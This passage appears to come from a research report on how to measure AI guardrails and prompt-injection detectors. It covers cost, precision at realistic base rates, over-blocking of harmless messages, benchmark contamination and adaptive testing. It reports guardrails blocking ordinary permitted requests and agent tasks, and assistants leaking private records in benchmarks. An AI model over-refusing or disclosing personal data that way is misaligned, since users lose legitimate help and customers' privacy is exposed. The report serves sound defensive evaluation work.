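Redacted logs are enough for learning about most jailbreaks, which rarely depend on a real card number, but they work badly for improving the redactor itself. When the redactor catches a card number, the log contains only `[CARD]`, and there is nothing to correct. When it misses a number written in words, the log contains the full number, so the most useful examples for improving it also put customers at risk. A reviewer could replace each missed number with an invented one in the same form, which would let the company train the detector without keeping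 the real number.

Using the same placeholder for every name also hides whether two names refer to the same person. "Send Anna's address to Anna" and "Send Anna's address to Mark" both become "Send [NAME]'s address to [NAME]", although only the second may be a privacy violation. Numbered placeholders, such as [PERSON 1] and [PERSON 2], would preserve the difference. LiSA's local rules depend on such distinctions, but its experiments don't compare full reports with redacted ones, so the size of the loss is unknown.

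Some safeguards also need identities, because a company can't limit each reporter's influence without knowing which reports came from the same person. It could replace account numbers with codes computed from a secret key and change the key every few months. The codes would hide names from reviewers, but they wouldn't make the logs anonymous. The OAIC's *Can personal information be used to develop or train a generative AI model* says that de-identified information is increasingly open to re-identification, which creates risks when the information leaves a company's control.

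Deleting logs early can also hide slow threats. SESG alerts the company's security team only after it has logged 30 detectable messages, so a fraud that produced one a day would never trigger an alert if logs were kept for only 14 days. Keeping only unusual messages for longer would help, but those may include especially personal ones.

Finally, what a guardrail has learned can outlast the conversation. An operator can find and delete a telltale phrase in a written rule, such as Lattice's mention of correctional facilities, but not a trace in a retrained model's parameters. According to PSC Europe's *Processing personal data in AI models*, an opinion from the European Union's data protection board (EDPB, 2024) concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and that each case requires an assessment of whether someone could extract the data. A guardrail that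 outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" probably reveals less than a chatbot, but its operator would still have to make that assessment.

The retraining method affects how easily a company can remove a customer's data. SESG starts each round from the original base model, so Sangfor could delete her messages and the variations generated from them, then train the next version without either. AdaptiveGuard builds each update on the last, so its operator would have to go back to a version from before her messages and repeat every later update without them.

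## What errors cost and how guardrails should be measured

An operator choosing between two versions of a guardrail needs to know which one's mistakes do less harm. Researchers often compare guardrails by F1, on test sets where harmful messages are common. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of these detectors. In the test sets that mixed attacks with normal behaviour, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

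Attacks are probably much rarer on a live service than in test data, so a guardrail with an excellent F1 score in testing can still be wrong almost every time it flags a message.

### One day's traffic

Lattice, the system that generates its own rules, had a precision of 90% and a recall of 93% on 326 harmful and 326 harmless conversations. This means it caught about 303 harmful conversations and wrongly flagged about 34 harmless ones, a false positive rate of roughly 10%. Broadhurst and colleagues acknowledge this rate and defend it for uses where missing harm is worse than raising a false alarm.

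If recall and the false positive rate stay the same, precision falls as harmful messages become rarer. With π as the share of messages that are harmful,

precision = π × recall ÷ [π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate]

Suppose a chatbot handles 100,000 messages a day and 100 of them are harmful. The table applies Lattice's rates and those of SESG, Sangfor's retraining system, after its gambling round:

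| | Lattice's rates | SESG's rates |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recall | 93% | 98.88% |
| False positive rate | 10.3% | 1.50% |
| Harmful messages caught | 93 | 99 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 10,300 | 1,500 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 6% |
| F1 in the original test | 91% | 98.6% |
| F1 on this traffic | 1.8% | 12% |

These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the share of harmful messages here. Ordinary questions about tolls would also probably cause fewer false alarms than the harmless messages in Sangfor's test, many of which its guardrail had already misjudged. SESG's false-alarm rate comes from only 6 false alarms in 399 harmless messages, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 3.2%. Precision would be 13% at the lower rate and 3% at the higher one.

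The unit of measurement matters too. Lattice judges a whole conversation, while SESG judges one request or exchange. A customer who sends six messages, each with an independent 1.5% chance of a false alarm, has nearly a 9% chance of at least one.

Abbasi and colleagues found a similar drop in precision with one of the detectors they trained. It ranked attacked sessions above normal ones 88% of the time, but with attacks in 2% of sessions, only 7.6% of its alerts were correct. That share ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on how many normal sessions looked suspicious, so a company needs to know what its harmless traffic is like as well as how rare attacks are.

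Broadhurst and colleagues let operators give precision more weight than recall when Lattice chooses its rules. This helps less than it seems to if half the test set is still harmful. If precision counts double, Lattice's own results score 2.73 (2 × 0.90 + 0.93), and Llama Guard's, with 98% precision and 50% recall, score 2.46. Lattice scores higher, although it would raise about ten times as many false alarms. An operator should calculate precision at the expected share of harmful messages before applying weights.

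### The cost of each response

Mistakenly blocking a customer can drive her away, whereas a mistaken warning takes her only a few seconds to read. *SkillGate* (2026), which concerns malicious add-on files for coding agents, therefore judges detectors mainly by how often they block legitimate files outright, along with their recall.

Suppose the toll assistant's guardrail flags a message that may be an attempt to get a false refund. If p is the probability that the flagged message is harmful, then

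expected cost = p × cost if harmful + (1 − p) × cost if harmless

The following assumptions are invented but plausible:

- A successful attack costs $200.
- A warning makes a quarter of attackers give up and costs 10 cents in annoyance when the customer is honest.
- Redaction removes the suspicious passage. It stops three quarters of attacks but spoils some honest requests, at an average cost of $2.
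- Escalation takes five minutes of staff time, or $4, and staff miss 5% of attacks.
- A block stops every attack, but one in 25 wrongly blocked customers leaves and takes $200 of business with her, an average of $8.

| Response | Cost if harmless | Cost if harmful | Expected cost, p = 1% | p = 6% | p = 50% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Allow | $0 | $200 | $2.00 | $12.00 | $100.00 |
| Warn | $0.10 | $150 | $1.60 | $9.09 | $75.05 |
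| Redact | $2 | $50 | $2.48 | $4.88 | $26.00 |
| Escalate | $4 | $14 | $4.10 | $4.60 | $9.00 |
| Block | $8 | $0 | $7.92 | $7.52 | $4.00 |

In the example, a warning has the lowest expected loss at roughly Lattice's precision. At SESG's 6% precision, escalation has a slightly lower expected loss than redaction. Blocking has the lowest expected loss only when more than about 22% of flags are correct.

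If a guardrail with Lattice's rates blocked every message it flagged, the company would lose about $84,000 a day. With no guardrail, it would lose $20,000 to 100 successful attacks. Blocking at SESG's rates would cost about $12,200, so it would be worthwhile. If each attack cost more than about $890, even blocking at Lattice's rates would be better than having no guardrail, and revealing a driver's address to a violent former partner surely does more harm than that.

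Staff time limits escalation to human reviewers more than the price per message suggests. At five minutes per flag, Lattice's 10,400 flags a day would take about 870 hours, or more than 100 full-time reviewers, and SESG's 1,600 would need about 17 full-time reviewers. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) adds that reviewers tire, although it models this with simulated people. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) proposes choosing which of a moderation model's verdicts to send for review by weighing the harm of an uncaught mistake against the reviewer's time.

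The costs are different when a customer pastes a card number by accident. She is honest, so a block risks losing her business even when the detector is right.

A company can also raise precision by checking fewer messages. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests concentrating checks on high-value decisions. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 messages ask for a refund or an address change, and these include 80 of the 100 attacks. A guardrail with SESG's rates would catch 79 of them and raise about 29 false alarms, so its precision would be 73%. It would miss the 20 attacks in the other messages, which is acceptable only if they can do little damage.

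### How often guardrails block harmless messages

The best evidence on over-blocking comes from real traffic. In *PGuard* (2026), versions of the guardrail blocked an average of 3.7% to 5.1% of questions and 2.3% to 2.8% of answers in harmless text traffic. At those rates, a service receiving 100,000 harmless questions a day would mistakenly block at least 3,700 of them, in addition to any blocked answers. The rates were below 1% on traffic that combined text with other media, so a figure from one service may not apply to another.

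Questions about security cause many more false alarms. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained a prompt-injection detector that reached an F1 of 98.8% on its standard test, but it blocked 31% of 872 harmless prompts, taken from public collections, that mentioned subjects such as security, instructions or system prompts. A software company's customers might write about these subjects every day, though toll customers rarely do.

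A higher threshold would not solve the problem, because the detector was often confident in its mistakes. Shire and Kim also retrained it with 419 specially prepared harmless examples. The false positive rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on similar test prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the prompts from public collections. A company that tested the retrained detector only on prompts like its training examples would wrongly conclude that it had fixed the problem.

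For assistants that use tools, one false alarm can stop a whole task. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen injection detectors on harmless outputs from an agent's tools. One was certain that the message "Password updated" was an attack. Another flagged 30% of outputs, which would have stopped 69% of tasks. This is close to what simple probability predicts. If a detector flags each output with probability f, a task with n outputs fails with probability

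1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The tasks averaged 3.5 outputs, which gives 71%.

Guardrails can keep over-blocking low. The best detector in Liu's agent tests flagged none of the 339 harmless outputs in one benchmark and 0.7% in another, while catching most attacks. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes a guardrail that flagged only 4.8% of harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer program.

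Studies also need to separate the guardrail's refusals from those of the model it protects. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counts every harmless prompt that goes unanswered, whatever the cause. The model alone refused 8% of 100 such prompts, and 26% went unanswered with a guard model, so the guard added about 18 percentage points. The same problem affects scores on harmful prompts. The percentages in the title of *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) show how many of the refusals credited to the guardrail actually came from it.

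### High scores on public tests

A guardrail may do well on a public test because it has learned to recognise the test's style. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts. Several contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier could learn that anything resembling an office email was safe. Under the usual method, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets, one classifier ranked a malicious prompt above a harmless one 99.6% of the time. When Fomin held out each dataset from training in turn and tested on it, this fell to 91.2%. Across four language models, the usual method overstated performance by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

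Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrails on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on the new ones. Young suggests that its training data may have included some of the public prompts.

However, about 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 7% of the new ones, so any guardrail that allowed most messages would lose accuracy on the new set. Recall doesn't depend on this mix, and it can be calculated from the published totals. Qwen3Guard's recall fell from about 90% to roughly a third, so its decline is real. Llama Guard 3 8B lost 26 points of accuracy, but its recall was close to 20% on both sets. Young also wrote the new prompts with attack styles that seemed likely to work, so they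 may be harder than typical new attacks.

*GuardNet* (2026) calls for similar caution. It reports that a widely used prompt-injection detector fell from a perfect F1 on one test to zero on 200 unseen prompts. Those prompts came from a benchmark of plain harmful and harmless requests, so the zero may partly reflect testing the detector on a task it wasn't designed for.

Whether a guardrail blocks too much or too little can even depend on the test. *TRACE* (2026) found that Google's ShieldGemma models blocked far too much. In Young's tests, they allowed about 95% of harmless prompts but missed more than half of the harmful ones. The wording of the guardrail's instructions may explain part of the difference, since it changed the smaller ShieldGemma's accuracy by up to 21 points.

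In Liu's results, detectors that caught the most attacks in one agent benchmark often did poorly in another, but their ranking by false alarms was fairly consistent. One detector caught 95% of attacks in a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2% in an agent benchmark, with the same 1% false positive rate in both. These results suggest that a company can start choosing a detector by comparing how many false alarms each candidate raises on the company's own harmless messages, which it has in abundance. It needs many messages because even a detector that raises no false alarms on 3,000 of them could have a true false positive rate as high as 0.1%.

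### Testing a guardrail as it changes

A fair test of adaptation would introduce threats in the order they appeared. *Recording-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal OT Intrusion Detection* (2026), a paper on industrial security, applies this rule strictly. For each attack campaign, the researchers use only earlier data to train the detector and set its threshold.

A guardrail that learns from its errors also needs to be tested on cases that weren't used to improve it. *BraveGuard* (2026) uses errors on one set of generated cases to improve the guardrail, but keeps outside benchmarks for the final evaluation. Testers should also repeat the tests on old threats after every update, as Ming and colleagues did for SESG.

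Unfamiliar harmless messages need a separate test. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) pairs each message stream that contains a change with one that does not. It counts a detection only if the detector raises no alarm on the unchanged stream, which reduced the success rate from 91.5% to 86.8%. A detector that raises no alarm when nothing changes may still raise one when the change is harmless, so a guardrail test could add a stream in which only the harmless messages change.

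Time and labour belong in the results because harm continues until the update is ready. Suppose a service receives 30 gambling requests a day and its guardrail misses 57% of them, as Sangfor's originally did. After retraining, it misses about 1%. The table shows how many requests would get through in the first 30 days:

| Time to notice the threat | Time to retrain | Requests missed |
|---:|---:|---:|
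| 10 days | 65 hours, by hand | 225 |
| 10 days | 16 hours, with SESG | 190 |
| 5 days | 16 hours, with SESG | 106 |

Faster retraining prevents 35 misses, while noticing the threat five days earlier prevents another 84. A test that measures response time only from when someone confirms the threat leaves out the larger delay, which comes before confirmation. The test should also record staff hours, including those spent on false leads.

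Testers should be free to change their attacks in response to the guardrail. Only one of the eleven evaluations examined by Abbasi and colleagues included attackers who could do this. Liu used fixed attacks and therefore treats the measured detection rates as upper limits. Fixed attacks give an adaptive guardrail an especially large advantage, because it can learn from attacks that don't change in response.

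### Testing accidents and attacks together

No benchmark published in 2026 appears to cover both accidental disclosures and deliberate attacks on a conversational assistant. The closest is PAGE, which accompanies *Persona Guardrail*. It tests both what users send and what the assistant does, using 2,180 messages, most of them from four simulated services. Another benchmark supplied 104 of the messages. Of the rest, 1,004 are harmless, 448 are adversarial, 444 fall outside the service's purpose and 180 are mixed.

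Some of the out-of-purpose messages are examples of an assistant's own errors, which can happen without an attacker. But the researchers designed PAGE around malicious users, and none of its four labels identifies private data that a customer shared by accident. The collection by Mo and colleagues covers 15 kinds of harm but doesn't separate accidents from attacks either.

Other benchmarks test for accidental disclosures, with no attacker involved. In *PrivacyBench*, Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and An (2025) gave assistants access to simulated personal records and found that they revealed secrets in up to 26.56% of interactions. Instructing the assistants to protect privacy reduced this to 5.12%, but they still retrieved the secrets. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tests whether agents that operate a computer share personal information inappropriately while trying to help. Both test for mistakes by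 the assistant, so neither would show whether a guardrail catches a customer's card number before the model receives it.

A company could extend PAGE by adding invented card numbers to half of its harmless user messages and half of its adversarial ones. Some numbers should contain typing errors or be written out in words, since fixed patterns often miss these. The company would need to measure whether the number reached the model, whether the attack succeeded and whether honest customers got an answer. A guardrail that blocked every message with a card number would keep the numbers from the model, but honest customers who included one would get no answer.
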